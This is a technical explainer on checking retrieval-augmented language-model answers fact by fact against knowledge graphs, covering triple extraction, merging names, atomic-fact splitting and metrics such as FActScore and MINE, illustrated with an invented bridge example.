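# Checking AI answers fact by fact against a knowledge graph built from retrieved text

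## What is being checked, and the steps of the check

Fact-level checking methods look for statements in a language model's answer that the retrieved texts do not support. A program splits the answer into small facts and compares each with the source texts. Many methods first convert the source, the answer or both into a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations, so that the program compares short, uniform statements instead of free prose.

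The answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the technique and set out its basic design. A search component, the retriever, finds the texts that look most relevant to the question. A language model, the generator, then takes the question and those texts as input and writes an answer. The original retriever searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. The paper calls this searchable text the system's non-parametric memory, as opposed to the parametric memory stored in the model's weights during training. Engineers can replace the text with a newer version without retraining the model, and readers can look up where an answer came from.

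The generator can go beyond the retrieved passages, because its output draws on both its weights and the passages. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from the Natural Questions benchmark, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. They reported this as a strength, because a system that can only copy from its passages would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages. The rest presumably came from the weights, so a reader can't trace them to a source.

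An invented case shows what can go wrong. Suppose the retriever returns this passage:

> The Kestrel Bridge was designed by Ines Okafor and opened in 1932. It replaced a ferry run by Reyes Ferries. In 2016 the bridge was closed to lorries after an inspection found corrosion.

From it the model produces this answer:

> The Kestrel Bridge, designed by Ines Okafor and built by Reyes Ferries, opened in 1932. It is 240 metres long and was closed to all traffic in 2016.

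The answer has three errors. It lists Reyes Ferries as the builder of the bridge, but in the passage the company ran the old ferry. Both names are real, but the relation between them is wrong. The answer also turns a closure to lorries into a closure to all traffic, which is an error of scope. Finally, it adds a length of 240 metres, which is not in the passage. The designer and the opening year are correct.

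### Why answers depart from their passages

Most explanations start from competition between what a model has memorised and the text it retrieves. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a paper on training models to keep to their evidence, summarises earlier work in which models fell back on memorised associations when these conflicted with retrieved text, and lost track of relevant evidence in long inputs. It also describes answers that are correct but not supported by the supplied evidence. Models can cite loosely related passages for such answers, so a citation does not reliably show that the answer is supported.

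*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) gives a more guarded account. Augenstein's group found that outright conflicts between a passage and a model's memory are common in artificial test sets but rare in text that a real search returns. Models were less faithful to long passages, but no single property of a passage predicted failure. Counter-intuitively, doctored passages swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which retrieval is supposed to keep current. Augenstein writes that how and when models use or ignore their context is "still poorly understood".

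How often a model invents answers depends heavily on the model and the length of the input. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database, so that every right answer was known in advance, and questioned 35 open-weight models about them. Some questions were about entities or details that the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was invented. With 32,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and top-tier models more typically to 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig could still test exceeded 10%. Models that were good at finding facts in the documents were not necessarily good at avoiding invention. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and trick questions don't represent ordinary use, so I would not read the percentages as rates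 for today's best systems.

### Support, truth and the three verdicts

A check against the passages tests whether they support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Even if the Kestrel Bridge is 240 metres long, the passage does not support that added detail. If the passage gives the wrong opening year, an answer that repeats 1932 is supported but false. Unsupported content is anything in an answer that the retrieved passages do not support, whether or not it is true. Many papers call it hallucination, a word that also covers falsehood.

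Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made this distinction for machine-written summaries of BBC articles. In one of their examples, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the year appeared nowhere in the article. But over 90% of the details that models added from outside the article were wrong, and more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues called these additions extrinsic hallucinations, and used "intrinsic" for errors that misuse material from the source. By these definitions, the 240 metres are an extrinsic hallucination, and naming Reyes Ferries as the builder is an intrinsic one.

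The same distinction matters for question answering. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes a typical failure in which a student asks which documents a country requires, and the model lists the ones in its references plus a few plausible extras. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, scores correctness and faithfulness separately because a response can contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims. A response can also keep to the evidence but fail to answer an answerable question.

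For each fact, a checker returns one of three verdicts based on entailment. A source entails a statement if the statement follows from it. For example, the passage entails "The Kestrel Bridge opened before 1940" even though it doesn't contain those words. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes this relation as $D \vDash s$, where $D$ is the source document and $s$ is the statement. Entailment models, which are classifiers that take a source and a statement as input, have their own names for the verdicts, and *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) applies those names to triples.

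| Verdict | Condition | Entailment label | Example for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \vDash s$ | Entailment | It opened in 1932. |
| Contradicted | $D \vDash \neg s$ | Contradiction | It opened in 1952. |
| Not covered | neither | Neutral | It is 240 metres long. |

Contradicted facts and facts that are not covered both count as unsupported content. The facts about the builder and the closure are harder to classify as one or the other than the fact about the length, because the passage names no builder and a closure to lorries does not strictly rule out a wider closure.

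Whether a document supports a sentence can also depend on outside knowledge. One source article in the collection that Ding and colleagues annotated mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. That follows only if the reader knows that the jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. Ding and colleagues therefore set up a separate class, Out-Dependent, for sentences that the document $D$ entails only in combination with outside knowledge $E$ ($D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$). About 9% of their 2,044 summary sentences belonged to this class. They counted about 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful and put another 16% in their "not sure" classes, which consist mostly of Out-Dependent sentences. If the source alone had to support every sentence, GPT-5's unfaithful rate would be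 around a fifth.

### From text to verdict

The unit of most graph-based checks is the triple, a statement in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Kestrel Bridge, designed by, Ines Okafor). A knowledge graph is a set of triples, or formally a subset of $\mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of relations. The entities are the graph's nodes, and the relations label its edges. If we add (Kestrel Bridge, replaced, ferry) and (Reyes Ferries, ran, ferry) to the triple about the designer, the graph has four nodes, and the bridge and the company are connected only through the ferry.

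In its full form the check has four steps:

1. An extractor, nowadays usually a language model, turns the retrieved passages into triples. These make up the context graph.
2. An extractor splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each. The bridge answer yields five: designer, builder, opening year, length and closure. Written as triples, they make up the answer graph.
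3. A checker compares each fact with the context graph, the text of the passages or both, and returns a verdict.
4. A rule combines the verdicts. A strict rule rejects the whole answer for one unsupported fact, while a milder one reports the share of facts with support.

Answers are split into separate facts because errors are often small. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, point out that a single wrong word can change what a text means, and that methods which score a whole text at once tend to miss it. A verdict on each fact also shows the reader which part of the answer to distrust. But splitting adds stages to the check, and Lavrinovics and colleagues doubt that pipelines which prompt a language model at every stage will prove robust. They want developers to publish the error rate of each stage. Errors accumulate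 even when each stage is good. If three stages each handled 95% of facts correctly, and their errors were independent, all three would handle about 86% of facts correctly.

Systems differ in what they turn into a graph. Some, such as RefChecker and *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), convert only the answer and compare each triple with the passages as plain text, which removes step 1. Others convert both the answer and the passages and measure how well the two graphs match. *HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) does this for legal documents. With this method, if the extractor misses a fact in the passages, that fact can look invented when it appears in the answer.

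Another design uses an outside graph that existed before anyone asked the question, such as Wikidata. Lavrinovics and colleagues describe two examples. KGR extracts the claims from a finished answer, checks them against an existing graph and corrects the answer where they fail. FLEEK turns claims into triples and verifies them against a graph or a web search. With an outside graph, a claim can pass even when the passage does not support it. The added detail about the Kestrel Bridge, for example, passes if the graph lists the bridge at 240 metres.

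### Two measures of a checker

Plain accuracy flatters a lazy checker. If 10 answers out of 100 are bad, a checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{bad answers caught}}{\text{all bad answers}} + \frac{\text{good answers passed}}{\text{all good answers}}\right)$$

A checker that passes every answer catches none of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A checker can score higher than that and still miss most of the bad answers. When Ding and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to check single sentences, it caught only 21.3% of the unfaithful ones, but its balanced accuracy was 60.4% because it passed nearly all the faithful ones.

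Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and balanced accuracy then depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The detector ranks three of the four bad-good pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. A high AUC shows that a useful cut-off exists, but the developer still has to find it.

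### Origins

The method combines two older lines of work, open information extraction and entailment. Banko and colleagues introduced open information extraction in 2007, using programs to extract relational statements from any text without a fixed list of relations. In 2019, Goodrich and colleagues applied the idea to summaries, estimating accuracy from the overlap between sets of extracted facts. The same year, Falke and colleagues ranked candidate summaries by how strongly the source document entailed them. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues showed that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than measures of word overlap did.

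*FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) checks a summary against its source text with a model that uses both texts and a graph of each. The graphs are written in abstract meaning representation, a notation that shows a sentence as concepts and the relations between them. In one example, a news article reports that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary says Trump said he would fire him. The two graphs are similar, but the summary's graph has no "consider" node. The model encodes the texts and the graphs separately, combines the results and classifies the summary as factual or not.

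FactGraph reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on news summaries, against 83.9% for FactCC+, a classifier that uses only text. The 2.4-point gap is an early and modest estimate of what a graph adds. The pooled figures also look better than they should, since FactCC+ scored only 68.0% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries in the test and 58.3% on the BBC ones. The BBC summaries were probably wrong so much more often that a classifier could raise its pooled score considerably just by telling them apart from the CNN and Daily Mail ones.

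Ribeiro and colleagues needed a specialised parser to build their graphs. From 2023, general-purpose language models were used for extraction instead. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, used one to break long answers into atomic facts, then checked these against sources such as Wikipedia. By 2024, Sansford and colleagues could extract their triples with Claude 2, an Anthropic model, using a single prompt and a few worked examples.

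## Turning retrieved passages into entities and relations

To build the context graph, an extractor has to identify the entities in the retrieved passages and the relations between them. Sansford and colleagues split this into entity detection, coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) and relation extraction. A language model can do all three at once, but each stage can introduce its own kind of error.

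### The bridge passage as a graph

In the passage about the invented Kestrel Bridge, entity detection should find the bridge, Ines Okafor, Reyes Ferries and the years 1932 and 2016. It should also find the unnamed ferry, lorries, inspection and corrosion. Haskins and Adams (2025) note in *KEA Explain* that FactAlign, an earlier checker, includes only named entities, which reduces its coverage. A graph of the bridge passage restricted to names and dates would omit the ferry, so it could not show what Reyes Ferries did.

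The second sentence of the passage begins with "It" and the third mentions "the bridge", so the extractor has to replace both with "Kestrel Bridge". Otherwise the graph may get a node called "it". *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such vague nodes were often among the most connected in graphs from OpenIE, an older extractor.

Search systems cut documents into chunks, and a chunk from the middle of an article may never name its subject. In *AutoOntic*, Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a benchmark that pairs single Wikipedia sentences with reference triples. On average, 48.8% of the reference triples had no support in their sentence. For example, one triple gives the ethnic group of Jacob Lawrence, but its sentence describes a series about the Great Migration and never mentions him. The extractors still recovered some of the unsupported triples,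 at less than a third of the rate for supported ones. Chepurova and colleagues attribute this to the extractors' outside knowledge. Adding such knowledge is a serious fault in a context graph, which should contain only what the passages state. If the model that wrote the answer has learned the same fact, its unsupported statement will match the graph.

Relation extraction then links the entities. One plausible context graph for the bridge passage is:

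| Triple | Source |
|---|---|
| (Kestrel Bridge, designed by, Ines Okafor) | Sentence 1 |
| (Kestrel Bridge, opened in, 1932) | Sentence 1 |
| (Kestrel Bridge, replaced, ferry) | Sentence 2 |
| (Reyes Ferries, ran, ferry) | Sentence 2 |
| (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016) | Sentence 3 |
| (inspection, found, corrosion) | Sentence 3 |

A reader or checker can use the right-hand column to trace a triple back to its source text. Some systems store more than a sentence number. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE-KG, a system for technical documents that keeps a supporting excerpt and a confidence score with every relation.

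The last triple has no link to the rest of the graph. In the passage, the bridge closed to lorries after the inspection, but no triple connects the two events.

### Three kinds of extractor

Fixed-schema extractors can use only relations from a predefined list. GenIE, a trained model of this kind, restricts its output so that every triple fits the list. A fixed list makes two sentences about the same fact more likely to get the same label, but the graph omits any fact the list does not cover. For example, if the list included "architect" and "opening date" but had no relation for one thing replacing another, the bridge graph would leave out the ferry.

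Open information extraction works without a preset list of labels. The OpenIE program that Mo and colleagues tested parses the grammar of each sentence, uses the parse and a trained classifier to split the sentence into short clauses, and forms triples from those clauses. Because it takes its labels from the wording, "profession", "job" and "occupation" become three separate relations. Many nodes are also long, incoherent phrases.

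Prompted language models can work either way. Zhang and Soh (2024), in *Extract, Define, Canonicalize*, argued that a long list of relations would exceed the model's input limit or that the model would ignore parts of it. Input limits have grown since then, so the first problem matters less. A program can also enforce a short list. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), the output format accepts only 28 relations. The prompt still needs detailed encoding rules, because otherwise the same fact could take different forms in the graphs of the two texts being compared and fail to align.

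Relations seem to be harder to extract than entities. *KGCQual* (2026) scores extracted triples against the grammar of the sentence they came from, and every system it covers did worse on verbs than on nouns. This matters for checking because, in errors like the one about Reyes Ferries, only the relation is wrong.

### Merging duplicate names

If a second passage calls Okafor the "architect" of "the Kestrel crossing", the graph has two nodes for one bridge and two labels for one relation. Canonicalisation replaces each set of variants with a single name.

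Zhang and Soh's method, Extract-Define-Canonicalize, focuses on relation names. They illustrate it with a short text that gives astronaut Alan Shepard's date of birth, his selection by NASA in 1959 and his place on the Apollo 14 crew.

1. **Extract.** A language model, given a few worked examples, writes triples in whatever terms it likes. It produces (Alan Shepard, bornOn, Nov 18, 1923) and (Alan Shepard, participatedIn, Apollo 14).
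2. **Define.** The model writes a definition of each relation. For "participatedIn", it writes that the subject took part in the event or mission that the object names.
3. **Canonicalize.** A program converts the definitions into vectors and looks for the most similar relations in the target list. The model then picks one or rejects them all. Here it replaces "participatedIn" with "mission" and "bornOn" with "birthDate".

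When given a fixed list of relations, the method discards a triple if no relation on the list fits. Without a fixed list, it starts with an empty list and adds each relation that has no equivalent already there.

The first round misses Shepard's selection by NASA. Zhang and Soh recover it in an optional second round, whose prompt includes the entities and relations found so far, plus relations that a trained search model rates as likely to occur in the text. This round produces (Alan Shepard, selectedByNasa, 1959), but only because that fairly obscure relation was on the target list.

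Zhang and Soh let the model reject every candidate, which they hope will avoid merges that are too broad. They mention an earlier clustering method that could merge relations as different as "is brother of", "is son of" and "was professor of". After such a merge, an answer that called someone's brother his son would match the graph.

KGGen, a system by Mo and colleagues, also merges entities. One call to a language model lists the entities in a text, and a second extracts the relations among them, each one to three words long. A program then converts all names to lower case and combines the graphs from the different texts. Next, the language model searches the full list of entities for one group to merge, and another call confirms or rejects the group. This repeats until several attempts in a row fail, after which the model compares the remaining entities with the existing groups in batches.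 KGGen merges relations the same way. In one graph, it merged "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses".

KGGen's prompts allow merges between words with "close semantic meanings". Such merges are reasonable in a graph used for search, where a near match is useful, but riskier in one used for checking. For example, "closed" and "restricted" are close in meaning, and the bridge answer is wrong because it ignores the difference between them. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little.

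Newer systems put more limits on merging. AutoOntic gives every entity a type and arranges the types in a hierarchy, so that Paris the city and Paris the person stay apart. It also instructs the model never to merge a type with one of its subtypes, such as "film" with "documentary film". In TRACE-KG, the model can only propose edits from a short list, and ordinary code checks and carries them out. Abolhasani and colleagues ran it on three technical standards and inspected 249 of these decisions by hand. Eleven (4.4%) merged different things and 16 (6.4%) distorted an entity's details. Among 120 finished entities, they found nine duplicates the system had failed to merge.

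### What a triple leaves out

According to the passage, the bridge closed to lorries in 2016. That statement involves a bridge, a class of vehicle and a year, but a triple can link only two of them. The extractor kept the bridge and the year and wrote (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016). The model's answer, that the bridge closed to all traffic in 2016, can produce the same triple, in which case the check misses the error.

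If the extractor had written (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, lorries) instead, the graph would not support a correct answer that mentioned only the year. Writing both triples keeps all the words but loses the connection between the year and the kind of vehicle. If the bridge had also closed to buses in 2020, the graph would contain two years and two kinds of vehicle, with nothing to show which year applied to which vehicle.

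Other details disappear in the same way. The sentences in this table are invented:

| What is lost | Sentence in the source | Bare triple | Unsupported claim that can now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Okafor chaired the bridge board until 1934. | (Okafor, chaired, bridge board) | Okafor chaired the board in 1950. |
| Condition | Cyclists may cross in light winds. | (cyclists, may cross, Kestrel Bridge) | Cyclists may cross in any weather. |
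| Quantity | The repair replaced 12 of the 96 cables. | (repair, replaced, cables) | The repair replaced every cable. |
| Negation | The inspection found no cracks. | (inspection, found, cracks) | The inspection found cracks. |
| Hedging | Road salt may have caused the corrosion. | (road salt, caused, corrosion) | Road salt caused the corrosion. |

A good extractor can avoid some of these losses, for example by using "found no" as the relation. But instructions to keep relations short, like the three-word limit in KGGen, make this harder. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) describes how language models oversimplify relations until uncertain, hypothetical or time-bound statements look like established facts. In a milder example from *Data Overdose?* (2025), the triple (subtle biomarkers, have been identified by, researchers) is accurate but omits that researchers had previously overlooked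 these biomarkers.

### Missing triples and bad triples

If extraction misses a triple, the context graph is incomplete and a correct fact can look unsupported. Noël and colleagues found this problem when HalluGraph missed entities in complex contracts. Extraction can also add an invented or over-general triple to the graph, which can let an incorrect fact pass the check.

Recall and precision measure the two separately. *From "Strings" to "Things" for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the standard definitions, based on a comparison with reference triples, usually written or approved by people:

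$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of extracted triples that match a reference triple, $FP$ is the number that match none, and $FN$ is the number of reference triples that the extractor missed. Suppose the reference for the bridge passage has eight triples, and the extractor produces six, of which five match. Precision is 5/6 (83%), recall is 5/8 (63%), and $F_1$ is 71%.

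When precision is measured against a reference list, a correct triple counts as an error if the list omits it. Chepurova and colleagues used lists that cover only 15 to 20 relations per subject area, so they report unmatched triples separately and don't treat them as mistakes. *GRID* (2026), a paper on security reports, uses a definition of precision better suited to fact checking. A language model accepts each extracted triple if the text directly supports it or if it is equivalent to a reference triple. The model must also give the supporting words or the matching triple.

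### The MINE test

Most recent systems report a score on MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges), which Mo and colleagues released with KGGen. It estimates how much of a text's information its graph retains. They had a language model write 100 articles of about 1,000 words each and list 15 facts from every article, then checked the facts by hand. The extractor being tested builds a graph from each article. For each fact, a program finds the nodes closest in meaning and collects everything within two relations of them. A language model then judges whether the fact follows from this part of the graph alone. The score is the share of facts that pass.

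In the original test, KGGen scored 66.1%, compared with 47.8% for GraphRAG, Microsoft's graph-based search system, and 29.8% for OpenIE. Scores have risen a good deal since, and *SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has the highest in the table below. Its system first has a language model ask and answer who, what, when, where, why and how questions about the text. The answers use names instead of pronouns because each must make sense without the source. The model then extracts triples from each question-answer pair. The table also includes *Wikontic* (2025), which fits its triples to the types and relations of Wikidata, and *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents.

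| System | Language model | MINE score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocraticKG | Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.3% | Choi and colleagues |
| PersonalAI 2.0 | Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | *PersonalAI 2.0* |
| AutoOntic, started from Wikidata types | GPT-4.1 | 88.0% | Chepurova and colleagues |
| Plain one-pass extraction | Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.8% | Choi and colleagues |
| Wikontic | GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | *Wikontic* |
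| KGGen | GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | Chepurova and colleagues |
| KGGen | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | Choi and colleagues |

The ranking is only approximate, because the papers use different judges and different models to match facts with nodes. Mo and colleagues measured 29.8% for OpenIE, for example, while Abolhasani and colleagues measured 56.0%. Comparisons within one paper are more informative. Using the same language model, Choi and colleagues got 86.8% with a single extraction pass and 69.1% with KGGen. They argue that systems that choose the list of entities first lose relations that do not fit the list.

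The score also depends on the language model. On a quarter of the articles, TRACE-KG scored 75.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91.4% with GPT-5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current ones would probably retain more.

Even with a high MINE score, checking can produce many false alarms. Suppose a correct answer has five facts and the graph retains each one independently, with probability equal to the MINE score. At 96.3%, the graph contains all five facts 83% of the time, so a rule that rejects an answer for one unsupported fact would reject about one correct answer in six. At KGGen's original 66.1%, it would reject seven in eight.

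A graph can also score well on MINE by copying the text. In the tests by Abolhasani and colleagues, AutoSchemaKG, another recent system, scored 95.1%, compared with 90.2% for TRACE-KG. But AutoSchemaKG's triples contained 3.6 times as many words as the articles, and by their measure of overlap, 36.5% of the text in its entity names was copied from the source. Long copied phrases preserve information, but they are a poor basis for matching one short triple with another.

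The judge may also accept facts that the triples don't fully support. It credited KGGen with the MINE fact that decentralisation gives users of cryptocurrencies more control over their funds. Mo and colleagues print a sample of the triples behind this verdict. The sample includes triples for cryptocurrencies being decentralised and for their providing control over funds, but none that connects the two. A judge that fills in such missing links could also accept false facts.

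MINE's main limitation is that it measures only what a graph retains, so an extractor could add a hundred invented triples to every graph without lowering its score. Chepurova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure precision.

Abolhasani and colleagues checked a small sample of 64 triples from TRACE-KG graphs for errors. Half were connected with facts that had passed MINE and half with facts that had failed. The researchers compared each subject, relation and object with the cited text. In the triples connected with passing facts, the text fully supported 88 of the 96 parts, and none was invented. In those connected with failing facts, it fully supported 77 of 96, and four were invented. Most of the faulty parts were too general or changed the text's meaning, and relations were wrong more often than entities.

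These figures are for parts of triples, and one bad part spoils the whole triple. Even in the better group, only 24 to 28 of the 32 triples could have been fault-free, depending on how the eight bad parts were spread among them. A checker that treats the graph as the truth inherits those faults. Outright invention was rare, so looking for entities that don't occur in the passage would miss most of them.

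### Ways to keep the detail

One remedy is to attach qualifiers to the edges of the graph. The closure could become (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, lorries) with the notes "year: 2016" and "cause: corrosion". Wikontic, AutoOntic and TRACE-KG all do something like this. TRACE-KG has eight qualifier fields, including time, place, condition and uncertainty. When Abolhasani and colleagues switched the qualifiers off, the MINE score on their 25-article subset fell from 91.4% to 82.4%. Removing any of the other three components they tested lowered the score less.

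Medical text depends heavily on such conditions. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) stores phrases like "during pregnancy" with each relation, and marks ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, as ruled out under that condition. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* represents negation with separate negative relations, so that a contradiction shows up in the graph.

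Qualifiers help only if the checker compares them, which is harder than comparing bare triples because one extractor may treat the lorries as the object and another may treat them as a qualifier. The checker also needs a rule for answers that omit a qualifier, since "the bridge closed in 2016" might be a harmless abbreviation or might suggest a complete closure.

Building richer graphs also takes computing time. TRACE-KG needed 876 calls to a language model and 2.8 hours to process 83 pages of standards, or about two minutes a page. The total includes merging entities and sorting them into classes, so qualifiers account for only part of the time. Still, the whole process would be far too slow for a check that has to finish before a user sees the answer, unless the developer builds the graph in advance.

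In a hypergraph, one relation can connect any number of entities, so a single closure event could join the bridge, the lorries, the year and the inspection. *Hyper-KGGen* (2026) proposes this because ordinary triples can only express relations between two things. But the checker then needs a rule for answers that match four parts of an event and get the fifth wrong. Training a specialised extractor is also difficult because, as *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* points out, labelled examples are lacking.

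The simplest remedy is to keep text with each triple. *Data Overdose?* adds a fourth element, a sentence of context that the language model generates to give the reason for extracting the triple. This sentence can preserve nuance, but it can also be wrong. Linking each triple to the original sentence avoids that risk.

*Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) gives an idea of how much the source text contributes. In a question-answering test, KGGen's graphs scored 60.7% on their own and 82.2% with the source text attached. A richer type of graph scored 70.7% and 83.9%. Attaching the text cut the gap from ten points to less than two, so graph quality mattered much less once the text was available.

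In the bridge example, a checker that follows the link from (Kestrel Bridge, closed in, 2016) to its sentence will find the word "lorries" and can catch the error. But it does so by reading the passage, using the graph only as an index. The index is also incomplete, because it omits any sentence from which the extractor took no triple.

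## Splitting an answer into atomic facts

The program must also extract facts from the answer, as it does from the passages, and it can lose detail in the same ways. If it leaves out an incorrect detail while splitting the answer, no later stage can catch the error, because the checker receives only the list of facts.

### The five facts of the bridge answer

The answer about the invented Kestrel Bridge has two sentences, which contain five facts:

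| Fact | As a sentence | As a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Ines Okafor designed the Kestrel Bridge. | (Kestrel Bridge, designed by, Ines Okafor) |
| Builder | Reyes Ferries built the Kestrel Bridge. | (Kestrel Bridge, built by, Reyes Ferries) |
| Opening year | The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1932. | (Kestrel Bridge, opened in, 1932) |
| Length | The Kestrel Bridge is 240 metres long. | (Kestrel Bridge, has length, 240 metres) |
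| Closure | The Kestrel Bridge was closed to all traffic in 2016. | (Kestrel Bridge, closed to, all traffic), year: 2016 |

The splitter must copy the bridge's name into the facts it takes from the phrase "built by Reyes Ferries", which has no subject of its own, and from the second sentence, which starts with "It". The triple for the closure needs a qualifier to record the year.

Suppose a splitter produces the claim "It was built by Reyes Ferries", which doesn't identify what was built. The passage mentions the company only as the operator of the old ferry, so a lenient checker could take "it" to mean the ferry and accept the claim.

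A split can also lose the scope of a claim, as a bare triple can. "The Kestrel Bridge was closed in 2016" omits "to all traffic", the words that made the answer wrong, so the shortened fact will probably pass the check.

### What a good split must do

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, judge splits by coverage, coherence and atomicity. Their example sentence describes Charles Babbage as a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", coverage is low and the false nationality goes unchecked. If it adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer", coherence is low, because that claim is not in the sentence. "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" is not atomic, because it combines a nationality with a profession. The best split has four facts, some of them false, because the splitter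 should reproduce the sentence's claims whether or not they are true.

Each fact must also make sense on its own and be something that evidence could confirm or refute, as *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a uniqueness score, which falls when facts from the same answer repeat each other.

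Evidence must be able to settle a fact, so opinions ("the bridge is a fine sight") and advice ("drivers should take the ring road") don't count. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, 661 of 678 extracted claims were factual, so filtering out the rest would have removed only 17. Answers to medical or travel questions probably contain more advice.

Making each fact small conflicts with keeping the conditions it depends on. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, the triple-based system by Hu, Ru and colleagues, turns this sentence into one triple for the population and separate ones for the year and the exclusion. The population triple loses both conditions, so a checker could reject it against a source that counts the overseas departments. VeriScore,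 which writes claims as full sentences, keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even if the population figure is right.

Coverage conflicts with the rule about evidence. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares two splits of a text about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The last sentence of the text lists the factors that the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore leaves this sentence out. The splitter from FActScore, the method that made atomic facts popular, keeps it but produces claims like "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which identify neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects.

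The splitter has to add words to make a fact understandable on its own, and it can add too much. Liu and colleagues inspected VeriScore's output by hand and found that it sometimes added context that the source text did not contain.

Some of these conflicts come from poor execution. *CREDENCE* (2026) proves that, given a perfect grammatical parser, a split can separate every compound statement without losing any entities. In practice, the conflict arises because splitters drop entities as they cut. According to the paper, repairing a bad split with fixed rules never increases the number of badly separated compounds, but a language model that repairs its own split can make it worse.

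### FActScore and its prompt

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and had three systems write a biography of each. A program cut the biographies into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each sentence into facts. The prompt contained only the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", followed by worked examples. Human annotators corrected the results, and a second group compared every fact with Wikipedia.

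The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ that the knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bridge answer would score 2 out of 5, or 40%. In the study, ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

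Annotators split InstructGPT's atomic facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model split answers too finely more often than too coarsely.

The annotators also needed a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that depend on an unsupported one. In one biography, the model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a television programme, and the splitter produced two facts: that she had appeared in it and that it was a television programme. The annotators found no support for her appearance, so they labelled the second fact irrelevant. Without this label, a checker could count the second fact as supported and credit the answer for it.

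Wanner and colleagues tested how much FActScore depends on the method used to split text into facts. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split them all with several methods. Depending on the method, the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the spread in scores comes from one weak method, which builds facts from a grammatical parse and produced sentences like "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other methods gave scores between 33.0% and 35.3%.

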